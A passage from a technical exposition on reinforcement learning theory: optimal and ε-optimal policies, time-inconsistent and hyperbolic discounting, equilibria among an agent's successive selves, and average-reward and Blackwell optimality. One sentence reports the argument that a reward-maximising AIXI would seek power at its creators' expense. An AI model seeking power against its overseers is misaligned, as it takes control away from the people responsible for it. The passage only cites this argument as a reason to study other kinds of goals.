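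The weights 0.9ᵏ and 0.4ᵏ are both summable, but with rewards above 1 the best possible tail σₜ can exceed the remaining weight. With weights 0.9ᵏ, σₜ is infinite at every step, while with weights 0.4ᵏ it is 0.8ᵗ, which tends to 0.

With weights of 0.5ᵏ, the boundary case, taking is worth exactly 1 at every step, so any policy that is certain to take eventually is optimal from the start. This is another environment with an optimal policy but no vanishing tail, since σₜ = 1 for all t. Waiting and taking both attain the maximum in the Bellman equation at every step, so an agent can follow the equation, always break the tie in favour of waiting, and earn 0.

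If we reduce the reward at step k slightly, to 2ᵏ · k/(k + 1), and keep the weights 0.5ᵏ, no optimal policy exists. Taking the reward at step k is now worth k/(k + 1), as in the waiting example without discounting. A summable discount and a finite optimal value therefore do not guarantee an optimal policy when rewards are unbounded. Choosing weights that fall fast enough to keep the weighted sum of the reward limits finite guarantees that one exists.

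An infinite optimal value causes a different problem if the environment also shows the agent a fair coin toss at each step. As before, the reward at step k is 2ᵏ and its weight is 0.9ᵏ. Suppose the agent looks only at the tosses on odd steps and takes the reward on the step after the first head. This is step 2n with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the weighted reward there is 1.8²ⁿ = 3.24ⁿ. Each n therefore adds 1.62ⁿ to the expected value, and the sum over all n is infinite.

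This policy attains the least upper bound, so it is formally optimal. But a policy that follows the same tosses and then waits one more step receives 1.8 times as much whenever a head appears. Both policies have infinite expected value, so expected value does not distinguish them. Leike assumes bounded rewards partly because unbounded ones make it hard to say which actions are optimal.

If both gains and losses are unbounded, a policy may have no expected value. Suppose that for each n = 1, 2, 3, …, the first reward is 2ⁿ with probability 2^(−n−1) and −2ⁿ with the same probability. Each gain contributes 1/2 to the expected value and each loss contributes −1/2. The gains sum to infinity and the losses to minus infinity, so the expected value is undefined.

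### Goals that are not sums of rewards

A general utility function may have no discount sequence to test. Wyeth and Hutter consider such functions partly because of the argument that a reward-maximising AIXI would seek power even at its creators' expense, which makes agents with other kinds of goals worth studying.

The existence result requires the utility function to be continuous. The gap after n steps of a history is the difference between the least upper bound and the greatest lower bound of the utilities of all histories that begin with those steps. The function is continuous if this gap tends to 0 along every infinite history. For a discounted sum of rewards between 0 and 1, the gap after n steps is at most Γₙ₊₁, the total discount weight of the remaining steps.

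Wyeth and Hutter use the undiscounted waiting example to show what can go wrong without continuity. The utility is 1 − 1/t if the agent first takes at step t, and 0 if it never takes. Two actions and a single blank percept are enough, since the utility depends only on what the agent does. However long the agent has waited, the gap between the supremum and infimum of the utilities still possible is 1, because it could wait forever and get 0, or take at an arbitrarily late step and get arbitrarily close to 1.

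Continuity is a condition on each history separately, but with finitely many actions and percepts it holds uniformly, so it does not repeat the mistake of the 2011 theorem. Suppose that for some δ there were arbitrarily long beginnings of histories with a gap above δ. The gap never grows as a history continues, so every shorter part of such a beginning also has a gap above δ. These beginnings therefore form an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each point. By Kőnig's lemma, the tree contains an endless branch. The gap would stay above δ along that branch, which contradicts continuity.

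The largest gap over all beginnings of length n therefore tends to 0. It can replace σₜ in the earlier proof, because two policies that agree for n steps have expected utilities that differ by at most this gap.

Some discontinuous goals still have optimal policies. Suppose the utility is 1 if the agent never receives a penalty and 0 otherwise. This utility is discontinuous because a penalty can always come later. But if a sequence of policies converges, the limit policy agrees with the later members for as many steps as we like, so it is just as likely to avoid penalties during those steps. Its probability of never receiving a penalty is therefore at least as high as any value that theirs approach, so an optimal policy exists in every environment with finitely many actions and percepts.

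An optimal policy may not exist when the goal is to receive the full reward at least once. In the version of the waiting example where taking at step k pays 1 with probability k/(k + 1), the agent can always improve its chance of success by waiting longer, but it fails if it waits forever.

AIXI's mixture may stop producing percepts, so Wyeth and Hutter also define continuity for utility functions on histories that end. Continuity requires the utility of ending very late to be close to the utility of continuing. A loss that is the same whenever the history ends violates this condition, but a loss that shrinks to 0 as the agent ages does not.

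### When a nearly optimal policy is enough

When no policy is optimal, an ε-optimal one may still exist. For each of five environments, the table gives an ε-optimal policy or shows that none exists.

| What the agent can do | Weights | Least upper bound of values | An ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take k/(k + 1) once, at step k | 1 | 1 | Take at the first step k ≥ 1/ε − 1 |
| Choose n at step 1 and receive 1 − 1/n | 1 at step 1, then any summable sequence | 1 | Choose some n ≥ 1/ε |
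| Take 2ᵏ · k/(k + 1) once, at step k | 0.5ᵏ | 1 | Take at the first step k ≥ 1/ε − 1 |
| Take 2ᵏ once, at step k | 0.9ᵏ | Infinite | None |
| Take at step k, then receive 1 for k steps | 1 | Infinite | None |

The values in the table are not normalised and are those at the start of the interaction. For ε = 0.01, the agent in the waiting example can take the reward at step 99. To be ε-optimal at every history, its policy must also be to take the reward immediately if it is past step 99 and the reward is still available.

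With rewards between 0 and 1 and a summable discount, an ε-optimal policy exists however many actions there are. Suppose for simplicity that all weights are positive and there are countably many percepts. At each step t, let the agent choose an action whose expected discounted reward, together with the optimal value still to come, is within εγₜ of the best possible. Such an action exists by the definition of a least upper bound. From step t onwards, the losses add up to at most

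εγₜ + εγₜ₊₁ + εγₜ₊₂ + … = εΓₜ

and dividing by Γₜ gives a loss of at most ε in normalised value. The agent can therefore be slightly careless at every step without the errors building up.

Without discounting, small errors at every step could add up to an infinite loss. Still, Don Ornstein proved a general result for non-negative rewards in 1969. Peerzada (2024), in *On the Existence of Stationary Optimal Policies*, states it for problems with countably many states. For every ε > 0, some rule that looks only at the current state earns at least 1 − ε times the optimal value from every state.

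This applies to general reinforcement learning if we treat each history as a state. With finitely many actions and countably many percepts, there are countably many histories, and every policy already depends only on the current one. So if the optimal value is finite at every history, some policy comes within a proportion ε of it at every history. When total reward cannot exceed 1, this policy is ε-optimal in the usual sense. When optimal values are unbounded, the guarantee is weaker, because losing 1 per cent of an optimal value of 1,000 means losing 10.

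If the optimal value is infinite and every policy has a finite value, every policy falls infinitely short of the optimum, so we can ask only for a policy whose value exceeds a chosen target. In the example with rewards 2ᵏ and weights 0.9ᵏ, taking the reward at step 12 is worth more than 1,000, but the problem gives no reason to choose 1,000 as the target rather than a higher number.

Even when the optimal value is finite, someone has to choose ε and keep it fixed. Suppose an agent in the undiscounted waiting example keeps tightening its standard, and takes at step t only if that brings it within 1/(t + 2) of the optimal value. Taking at step t falls short by 1/(t + 1), which always exceeds that bound, so the agent waits forever and earns 0.

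## Discounts that change as the agent ages

Lattimore and Hutter also let the agent use a different sequence of weights at each age, rather than one sequence for life. If all these sequences are summable, the existence theorem guarantees an optimal policy at every age. But an agent that always takes the best action by its current weights may still do very badly, because it may never carry out the plan that made that action look best.

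### Waiting forever with a moving horizon

A fixed lifetime causes no trouble in the waiting example, because the agent's plan to take at its last step never changes.

An agent with a moving horizon of H = 2 counts only the current reward and the next one. At step 1, taking gives 1/2, while waiting once and then taking gives 2/3, so the agent waits. At step 2 it could collect the 2/3, but it now also counts the 3/4 available at step 3, so it waits again. It does the same at every step and earns 0. Any longer horizon gives the same result, because the agent always plans to take at the last step it counts. With H = 1 the agent takes immediately and earns 1/2, which is more than it earns here with any longer horizon.

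Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead also have a moving horizon. Lattimore and Hutter think that serious failures of this kind are rare in games, presumably because few games have rewards arranged like those in the waiting example.

People change their plans in a similar way. Many prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but prefer $20 now to $50 in three weeks. Hyperbolic weights of 1/(1 + delay), with the delay in weeks, reproduce both choices. The $50 is worth $12.50 at a delay of three weeks, less than $20 now. When both delays are three years longer, the $50 is worth about 31 cents and the $20 about 13 cents.

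### Which discounts are time consistent

An agent is time consistent if, in every environment, its weights at different ages favour the same policies. Write dₖ(t) for the weight that the agent gives at age k to the reward of step t. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the agent is time consistent exactly when its later weights are a rescaling of its first ones, so that for every age k there is a positive number αₖ with

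dₖ(t) = αₖ · d₁(t) for all t ≥ k

Rescaling doesn't change which policies are optimal, because it multiplies the value of every policy by the same positive number. Dividing by Γₜ in the definition of value is one such rescaling.

The agent's preferences stay consistent as it ages only if its later weights are a rescaling of the first ones. If they are not, and no weights are zero, then two future steps have weights in one ratio at age 1 and a different ratio at some later age k. We can then offer the agent a smaller reward at the earlier step or a larger one at the later step, with sizes chosen so that its preference switches between the two ages. Zero weights need a similar argument. With the hyperbolic weights above, now counting the delay in steps, the weight of step 3 is 2/3 of the weight of step 2 at age 1, but 1/2 of it at age 2. If the agent can have a reward of 0.6 at step 2 or 1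 at step 3, it plans at age 1 to wait for the 1, but at age 2 it takes the 0.6.

Now suppose that the weights depend on delay alone, so that dₖ(t) = w(t − k). Consistency between ages 1 and 2 requires

w(t − 2) = α₂ · w(t − 1) for all t ≥ 2

Each weight is therefore the previous one divided by α₂, which is geometric discounting with γ = 1/α₂. The weights are summable only if γ is below 1. The economist Robert Strotz proved the corresponding result for continuous time in 1955. A moving horizon and hyperbolic discounting depend only on delay but are not geometric, so neither is consistent.

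Many more discounts are consistent if the weights can depend on the agent's age. The agent only has to keep its first sequence of weights, so that the weight of each step never changes. A fixed lifetime works this way, and so does power discounting, which gives step t the weight t^(−β) for some β above 1. At age 1, these weights are identical to the hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + delay)^β. After that, the power agent keeps the sequence, while the hyperbolic agent restarts it at every step. With β = 2, the power agent at age 10 gives the next reward 83 per cent of the weight of the current one, while the hyperbolic agent still gives it 25 per cent.

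Kim and Lee use "time-consistent discount sequence" for any summable sequence the agent keeps in this way. Their results for a universal agent also require the effective horizon to stay bounded as the agent ages, which rules out power discounting.

### What inconsistency can cost

Suppose that at each age the agent follows a policy that is optimal by its current weights. Its regret is the value it loses compared with the best policy, measured by the weights of age 1. Lattimore and Hutter bound the regret by the amount that the weights change between successive ages. Let

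Δₖ = |dₖ(k + 1) − dₖ₊₁(k + 1)| + |dₖ(k + 2) − dₖ₊₁(k + 2)| + …

and let t be a step from which no policy can expect more than ε by the weights of age 1. Then

regret ≤ ε + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₜ₋₁

To prove this, let πₖ be the policy that copies the agent's actual behaviour before step k and then follows the optimum of age k forever. The values of πₜ and the actual agent under the weights of age 1 differ by at most ε, because the two act alike before step t. We still need to bound the gap between π₁ and πₜ. Measuring this gap by the weights of age 2 instead changes it by at most Δ₁, since the two policies agree at step 1 and no reward exceeds 1. π₂ is at least as good as π₁ under the new weights, so replacing π₁ with π₂ cannot shrink the gap. Repeating these two moves, we eventually compare πₜ with itself, where the gap is 0.

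One step of the printed proof mistakenly applies ε to a difference measured with the weights of age t, although ε is defined with the weights of age 1. Introducing πₜ at the start, as above, fixes this.

The bound is useful when a program can only look a limited number of steps ahead. Suppose that the reward of step i has weight 0.9ⁱ, but the agent counts only N = 50 rewards at a time. The full sequence is consistent, but the truncated one is not, because a new reward comes into view at every step. That reward is the only difference between the weights of ages k and k + 1, so Δₖ = 0.9^(k + 50). The weights of age 1 are zero after step 50, so we can choose ε = 0 and t = 51, which gives

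regret ≤ 0.9⁵¹ + 0.9⁵² + … + 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.046

Lattimore and Hutter's formula counts the steps slightly differently, summing the terms from 0.9⁵⁰ to 0.9⁹⁸, and gives about 0.051. Either way, the regret is very small compared with the greatest possible total of 9. This regret leaves out rewards after step 50, which the agent ignores at age 1. Counting them adds at most 0.046, so the agent loses less than 0.1 in all, or about 1 per cent.

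For an undiscounted moving horizon, the bound is useless. With H = 2, every Δₖ equals 1 and t = 3, so the bound is 2, which is the most any policy could earn in the two steps that count. The actual regret in the waiting example is 2/3.

No better bound of this form is possible in general. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that, at every age, ignores the current reward but counts all later ones up to a deadline. It can start collecting a steady reward at any time, but the reward is slightly higher if it starts one step later, so it always puts off starting. With t = 102, the agent at age 1 expects almost 100 but receives none of the rewards it valued at that age, while the bound is just over 100.

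### An equilibrium among successive selves

An agent that knows its discount weights will change can plan for the change. Lattimore and Hutter compare such an agent to a recovering alcoholic who pours the alcohol away in the morning because the temptation will be stronger in the evening.

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 4 at step 1 and nothing later, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take 3 at step 2 and nothing later, or 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3. (Dividing these rewards by 4 would bring them into the usual range.) At age 1 the weights of the three steps are 2, 1 and 2, so the best sequence is 1, 1, 3, which is worth 9. At age 2 the weights of steps 2 and 3 are 3 and 1, so taking the 3 immediately is worth 9 and waiting is worth 6. An agent that continues will end up with 1 and then 3, which is worth only 5 by its age-1 weights. It does better to take the 4 at step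 1, which is worth 8 by the same weights.

If we cut the tempting reward at step 2 from 3 to 1, the agent should continue, because at age 2 it will prefer to wait for step 3. Changing an option the agent does not want at age 1 has therefore changed what it should do at age 1. Except when options tie, no single sequence of weights produces this behaviour. Lattimore and Hutter use a version of this example to show that planning around one's later selves is not equivalent to ordinary maximisation under some other discount.

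The general method, which goes back to Strotz, again treats the agent at each step as a separate player, who judges the outcome by the weights for that age. A policy is a subgame perfect equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating alone, at any history. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one such equilibrium exists if the weights for every age satisfy the tail condition.

Their proof first sets all rewards after step n to zero. The game is then finite, so we can find an equilibrium πₙ by working backwards from step n. By compactness, some subsequence of π₁, π₂, π₃, … converges to a policy π. If a player could gain by deviating from π, by continuity it could also gain by deviating from πₙ for some n large enough that the rewards set to zero hardly matter to it. But πₙ is an equilibrium, so no such gain is possible.

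The equilibrium need not be unique. In the waiting example with H = 2, a player waits if the next player is going to take, and otherwise takes. There are therefore exactly two equilibria: either the players at odd steps take, and the agent earns 1/2, or the players at even steps take, and it earns 2/3. By the same reasoning, a moving horizon of H steps has H equilibria, in which the agent earns between 1/2 and H/(H + 1).

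Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first player can pick the better of the two equilibria by waiting. But the second player is then in the same position and could also wait, hoping for 3/4. If every player reasons like this, the agent is back to waiting forever. Lattimore and Hutter say the question of how the players should choose an equilibrium is surprisingly understudied, and count it as another reason to use consistent discounts.

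### Finding an equilibrium

The compactness proof gives no method for computing an equilibrium. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) gives one for Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. The agent discounts geometrically at every age, but its discount factor changes with age and approaches a limit. For example, an agent with a factor of 0.95 prefers a reward of 110 in four steps to a reward of 100 in three. If its factor drops to 0.75 one step later, it then prefers the reward of 100.

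For any two policies that depend only on the current state, the difference in value is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor. Unless two such policies have the same value at every discount factor, they can therefore tie for best at only finitely many. If the limit of the players' discount factors is not one of these, then from some age T onwards the same policies are optimal for every player, and all these players can share one of them. Working backwards from step T − 1, with each player's own discount factor, then gives the earlier players' actions.

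Gan and colleagues show that deciding whether some equilibrium begins with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, which rules out any polynomial-time algorithm. The problem is this hard even if the discount factor is constant up to step T and 0 afterwards, because a short description can specify a huge T. If the discount factor never changes, an algorithm can find an optimal policy in polynomial time.

An equilibrium may also need to depend on more than the current state, unless it randomises. Suppose an agent receives 0.5 at every step until it does a chore, 0 at the step when it does the chore, and 0.9 at every step after that. The agent gives weight 1 to the current reward, 1/2 to each of the next three and 0 to the rest. Doing the chore now is worth 1.35. Putting it off is worth 1.4 if the agent will do it at the next step, but only 1.25 if the agent will never do it. Neither "always do it"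 nor "never do it" is therefore an equilibrium. A policy that uses the history can be an equilibrium by doing the chore only at even steps. A policy that depends only on whether the chore is done has to randomise, doing it with probability about 0.78 at each step, which makes both actions worth 1.35.

*Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proves that such randomised equilibria exist for general discounts when there are finitely many states and a continuous range of actions. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (Cao and Wang, 2026) extends this to countably many states and unbounded rewards. It also studies an algorithm that repeatedly replaces a policy with each player's best response to it, computed with a bonus for randomising. Under strong discounting, the algorithm converges to the only equilibrium.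 In a two-state example with weak discounting, the equilibrium can still be unique, but the algorithm may alternate between two policies forever.

### Tests in simulation

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) compares discounts in AIXIjs, a simulator for general reinforcement learning. The agent knew its environment, as AIμ does, and planned by Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of actions from simulated futures. At each step it could take a reward of 4 or work towards a reward of 1,000, which took six consecutive steps to reach. Each run lasted 200 steps. The researchers counted a change of plan whenever the agent's action differed from the one it had planned a step earlier.

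| Discount | What the agent did | Total reward | Changes of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ from 0.1 to 0.4 | Took the small reward | 792 | 0 |
| Geometric, γ from 0.6 to 1 | Worked towards the large reward | 33,000 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, κ from 1 to 1.6 | Worked towards the large reward | 33,000 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1.8 | Always planned to start on the large reward at the next step | 792 | 200 |
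| Hyperbolic, κ from 2 to 3 | Took the small reward | 792 | 0 |
| Power, β = 1.01 | Took the small reward for about 100 steps, then increasingly the large one | 15,412 | 0 |

The table takes the two hyperbolic ranges from the conference abstract by Lamont and colleagues. The full paper reverses them, but the abstract's version fits the formula, since a larger κ makes an agent less patient.

The behaviour at κ = 1.8 is the same kind of procrastination as in the waiting example, but the simulation is poor evidence of which discounts cause it. By the published formula, even at κ = 3 the large reward is worth 62.5 if the agent starts immediately, while taking one small reward first lowers the total to about 56.6. An exact planner would therefore start immediately at every κ in the experiment, and it would also do so with power discounting. The difference between this and the simulated behaviour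 must come from the tree search or its implementation.

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, ran a much larger test on 50 Atari video games. They compared a hyperbolic agent that restarts its discount weights at every step with one that keeps its first weights and is therefore consistent. Averaged over three training runs per game, the consistent agent scored higher in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18 per cent. But only the consistent agent received the step number as an input. When the restarting agent received it too, the consistent agent scored higher in 33 games, and its median improvement fell to 8 per cent.

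The remaining advantage may come from patience rather than consistency itself, because an agent that keeps its hyperbolic weights also becomes more patient as it ages. Both agents approximated these weights by mixing ten geometric discounts, and the most patient of the ten comes to dominate as the consistent agent ages. Moghimi and colleagues also tested an agent that used only the most patient discount. The consistent agent beat it in 36 games, which suggests that patience is not the whole explanation, although the single-discount agent did not receive the step number either.

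## Average reward: undefined values and optima never reached

An average gives every step the same weight, whatever the agent's age, so ageing gives the agent no reason to change its plans. The average value of a policy π is

U(π) = lim (1/m) · E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ ] as m → ∞

This definition works well in finite-state Markov decision processes, but in general reinforcement learning it can fail in ways that a summable discount rules out.

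### A mean that never settles

Hutter gives a sequence of rewards that has no average: one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before.

| Run | Steps so far | 1s so far | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two 0s | 3 | 1 | 0.333 |
| Four 1s | 7 | 5 | 0.714 |
| Eight 0s | 15 | 5 | 0.333 |
| Sixteen 1s | 31 | 21 | 0.677 |
| Thirty-two 0s | 63 | 21 | 0.333 |

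The mean is exactly 1/3 at the end of every run of 0s and approaches 2/3 at the ends of the runs of 1s. Each run is longer than all the earlier runs together, so the mean keeps oscillating however long the agent is observed. For example, it is 1/3 after 1,023 steps and about 2/3 after 2,047.

An agent can produce such a sequence through its own choices. Suppose one button always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0. A policy that alternates between them in runs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on presses has no average value. Other policies have an average value, but we cannot call any of them the best until we decide how to score policies without one.

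*Complete Certificates for Long-Run Average Costs* (Bahari Kordabad, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example with the 0s and 1s exchanged, presented as a Markov chain (a Markov decision process without choices). The chain's state is the number of steps so far, so the chain needs infinitely many states.

### Lower and upper limits

The usual fix is to replace the limit of the mean reward with its lower or upper limit. The lower limit is the limit, as n goes to infinity, of the greatest lower bound of the means from step n onwards. The upper limit uses the least upper bound instead. Both exist for every sequence of bounded rewards, and they are equal exactly when the mean converges.

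The choice between the lower and upper limits of average reward can change which policy is best. Suppose the agent's first action decides whether it receives Hutter's doubling sequence or a reward of 1/2 at every step. The average reward of the doubling sequence has a lower limit of 1/3 and an upper limit of 2/3. The constant reward is therefore better by the lower limit, and the doubling sequence by the upper limit.

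*History-dependent evaluations in POMDPs* (2020) studies partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the agent does not see the state. It interprets the lower limit as pessimism about how long the interaction will last. The two limits agree if there are finitely many states and the agent has finite memory. An agent with infinite memory may be able to achieve a higher upper limit than any agent with finite memory can.

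For example, suppose a single fair coin toss decides whether the left or the right button always gives reward 1, while the other always gives 0, and the agent never sees its rewards. The agent presses the two buttons in alternating runs, and the nth run lasts n! steps, so each late run is far longer than all the earlier ones together. In either case, the mean reward approaches 1 at the ends of the rewarded button's runs and 0 at the ends of the other's. Its upper limit is therefore 1 and its lower limit is 0, although the agent never learns which button is rewarded.

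This result depends on taking the limit separately for each outcome of the coin toss. If we take the expectation before the limit, every policy here has value 1/2, because the expected reward is 1/2 at every step. The definition of U(π) takes the expectation first. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (Hong and Tewari, 2025) does too, using the lower limit. *Strategy Complexity of Point Payoff, Mean Payoff and Total Payoff Objectives* (Mayr and Munday, 2022) takes the limit first, and its agent maximises the probability that the lower limit of its mean reward is at least 0.

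### An optimum that no policy reaches

Even when every policy has an average value, there may be no best policy. Suppose we change the waiting example so that an agent that takes at step k receives k/(k + 1) at that step and every later one. Taking at step k then has an average value of k/(k + 1), and waiting forever has a value of 0. Policies can have values arbitrarily close to 1, but none reaches 1. Using the lower or upper limit of the mean reward makes no difference, because the mean converges for every policy.

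As with undiscounted total reward, ε-optimal policies still exist, but the value is not continuous at the policy that waits forever.

Hutter's version of the waiting example gives only one reward and illustrates a different problem. That reward divided by the lifetime m tends to 0 as m grows, so every policy has an average value of 0 and is optimal. The problem is only that the policies that are optimal for each finite lifetime converge to waiting forever as the lifetime grows.

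The permanent version has this problem too. If the agent lives for m steps, taking at step k earns (m − k + 1) · k/(k + 1) in total, which is largest when k + 1 is close to √(m + 2). An agent that lives for 98 steps should take at step 9, for a mean reward of 0.83, and one that lives for 9,998 steps should take at step 99, for a mean of 0.98. The best mean tends to 1 as the lifetime grows, but the limit of these optimal policies waits forever and has an average reward of 0.

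The example also depends on the choice being irreversible. Xia and colleagues discuss an environment from Martin Puterman's textbook in which the agent starts in state 1. In each state i, it can stay for a reward of 1 − 1/i or move to state i + 1 for a reward of 0. A policy that looks only at the current state either eventually stays in one state forever, with an average reward below 1, or keeps moving and earns nothing. But the agent can instead stay i times in each state i before moving on. By the time it leaves state i, its mean reward is (i − 1)/(i + 3), which is 0.96 for i = 100 and tends to 1. This environment therefore has an optimal policy in general reinforcement learning, where policies may use the whole history.

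### Indifference to any finite stretch

Changing the rewards of any finite stretch of steps has no effect on the average value. To prove this, Hutter splits the first m rewards at a fixed step k:

m · U₁,ₘ = (k − 1) · U₁,ₖ₋₁ + (m − k + 1) · Uₖ,ₘ

where Uₖ,ₘ is the mean reward from step k to step m. If we divide by m and let m grow, the first term on the right vanishes and the factor in front of Uₖ,ₘ tends to 1. The mean from step 1 and the mean from step k therefore have the same limit, if they have one.

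An agent that earns 0 for a million steps and 1 at every later step has the same average value as one that earns 1 from the start. Even a loss that grows without limit can leave the average unchanged. If the agent earns 0 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 1 at all other steps, it loses about √m in the first m steps. That is about 1/√m per step, which shrinks to 0 as m grows, so the average is still 1.

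Early actions can still matter, because they may determine which rewards are available later. But if the agent can always recover from a delay, a policy that does nothing for any finite number of steps and then acts optimally is itself optimal under this criterion. As the delay grows, these policies converge to one that does nothing forever.

### Why averages work in finite Markov decision processes

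In a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state achieves the highest average reward from every starting state. As Mayr and Munday note, such a policy can be optimal for both the lower and upper limits of the average reward, and an algorithm can find it in polynomial time.

The proof is easiest to follow when the best average J is the same from every state. There is then a number v(s) for each state s such that

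J + v(s) = max over actions a of { r(s, a) + E[ v(s′) | s, a ] }

where s′ is the next state. This is the Bellman equation for average reward. The function v is the bias, and differences in v measure how much total reward the agent gains or loses by starting in one state instead of another. For example, suppose a machine earns 1 per step while it works, and a broken machine earns nothing during the one step it takes to repair. Then J = 1, and the bias is 0 for the working state and −1 for the broken one.

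No action can make the right-hand side exceed J + v(s). If we apply this at each of the first m steps and add up the results, the bias terms cancel except at the two ends:

E[ r₁ + … + rₘ ] ≤ mJ + v(s₁) − E[ v(sₘ₊₁) ]

This holds for every policy, including those that use the whole history. With finitely many states, v is bounded, so the last two terms divided by m go to zero as m grows, and even the upper limit of the mean cannot exceed J. If a policy always chooses a maximising action, the inequality becomes an equality and the mean converges to J. If the best average differs between states, the proof needs a second equation for the averages.

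Hong and Tewari need a constant J for another reason. Their agent has to learn how its environment works, and if it can enter a bad state that it can't leave, exploring may reduce its reward by the same amount at every later step. When J is constant and the bias is bounded, the agent can also use discounted reward in place of average reward. The best discounted value, normalised to lie between 0 and 1, then differs from J by at most (1 − γ) times the largest difference in bias. If biases differ by at most 10 and γ = 0.999, the error is at most 0.01.

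### Blackwell optimality

In finite Markov decision processes, a stricter criterion can also distinguish between policies that average reward ranks equally. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that in every such process, a single policy is optimal for all discount factors γ close enough to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) summarises the proof. A Blackwell optimal policy also has the best average value, but not every policy with the best average value is Blackwell optimal.

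If a policy π looks only at the current state, its unnormalised discounted values satisfy one linear equation for each state:

vπ(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ · E[ vπ(s′) | s, π(s) ]

Solving these equations gives each value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is zero at only finitely many γ unless it is zero for all of them. Because there are finitely many policies and states, there is some threshold below 1 above which the ranking of policies in each state stays the same for all γ < 1. A policy that is optimal at one γ in this range is therefore optimal throughout it.

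Such a policy cannot waste reward early on. Suppose the agent can repair its machine immediately or take a detour that delays the repair by one step. Both plans have an average value of 1, but the detour loses one step's reward, so the immediate repair is better for every γ above 0.

Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, call the average criterion "often too asymptotic" and describe a series of stricter criteria. These compare policies with equal averages by their bias, then compare those with equal biases by a further quantity computed from the bias, and so on. A Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal under every criterion in the series.

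Such a policy is hard to learn from data. In one of Boone and Tuynman's examples, one policy earns an average of 2 and collects an immediate 3 from one of the states, while another earns an average of 2 + θ and collects nothing at first. The second policy is better if θ is above 0, however slightly, and worse if θ = 0. No amount of noisy data can establish that θ is exactly 0. Boone and Tuynman construct an algorithm whose probability of recommending a wrong policy tends to zero. But an algorithm can stop after finitely many steps and guarantee its answer with a chosen confidence only if exactly one policy satisfies the Bellman equation for average reward. This holds whether the goal is the best average, the best bias or Blackwell optimality.

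Finding a Blackwell-optimal policy may also require a discount factor very close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) tightens the known bounds on the threshold above which every discount-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. It cites earlier examples with n states in which 1/(1 − γ) at the threshold is of the order of 2^(n/3). With 60 states this is about a million, so γ would have to be around 0.999999, and the running time of standard methods for discounted problems grows with 1/(1 − γ). The paper also shows that the series of criteria can stop early, after a number of stages that grows roughly like the square root of the number of states.

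Blackwell's theorem extends to some problems beyond this setting but not to others. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) extends it to agents that care about risk as well as expected reward. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) gives a counterexample for robust Markov decision processes, in which the agent plans for the worst transition probabilities in a given set. In the counterexample, the values of two actions cross infinitely often as γ approaches 1, so no policy stays optimal.

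### What fails with countably many states

The waiting example is not a finite Markov decision process, because its state has to record how long the agent has waited. Treating each history as a state also produces infinitely many states.

With infinitely many states, there may be no Blackwell-optimal policy. In the waiting example with permanent rewards, the normalised discounted value of taking at step k is γ^(k−1) · k/(k + 1). This is 1/γ times the unnormalised value in the original example, so the best k is the same, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The values of any two policies still cross only finitely often as γ varies, but with infinitely many policies there is no last crossing.

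The Bellman equation for average reward can also have false solutions. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues show this with a queue in which there is nothing to decide. At each step a customer arrives with probability 1/3, and otherwise one customer leaves if there is anyone in the queue. The reward is 1 when the queue is empty and 0 otherwise. The queue is empty half the time, so the average reward is 1/2. But the equation also holds at every state for J = 1 if we set

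v(x) = 3 · (2ˣ − x)

where x is the number of customers. At x = 0, for instance, the left side is 1 + 3. The right side is also 1 + 3, because the reward is 1 and v equals 3 at both possible next states. At x = 1, both sides equal 4, since the reward is 0 and the expected next value is (1/3) · 6 + (2/3) · 3.

The false solution is possible because v is unbounded. The expected value of v grows by about 1/2 per step in the long run, so it does not tend to zero when divided by the number of steps. Textbook proofs exclude such solutions by limiting how fast v may grow along the chain's path. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues replace this limit condition with conditions that one can check at each state separately.

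Their conditions are enough to prove a bound on the average in any countable chain. They guarantee that every true bound has a proof only if the chain can get from each state to every other, returns to each state in finite expected time and has a finite expected absolute cost in the long run. In such a chain, the average also converges to the same limit from every starting state. This result does not apply to general reinforcement learning when histories serve as states, because a history only gets longer and so never recurs.

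In countable processes, the current state may also not be enough information to act well. Mayr and Munday prove that, for their mean-reward goal, an ε-optimal policy may need to depend on both the number of steps taken and the total reward collected so far. Tracking only one of these is not enough, even with any finite amount of additional memory. Policies in general reinforcement learning can compute both from the history.

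### Two ways to compare averaging with discounting

One way to compare the two criteria is to keep the agent at step 1 and let γ approach 1 in geometric discounting. *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits* (Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang, 2013) states the classical result that, for bounded rewards, the lower and upper limits of the normalised discounted value lie between the lower and upper limits of the mean. So if the mean converges, the discounted value converges to the same number. For the doubling sequence, neither converges. The mean swings between 1/3 and 2/3, but the discounted value swings only between about 0.497 and 0.503 as γ approaches 1.

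Hutter instead keeps the discount sequence fixed and lets the agent grow older. Let

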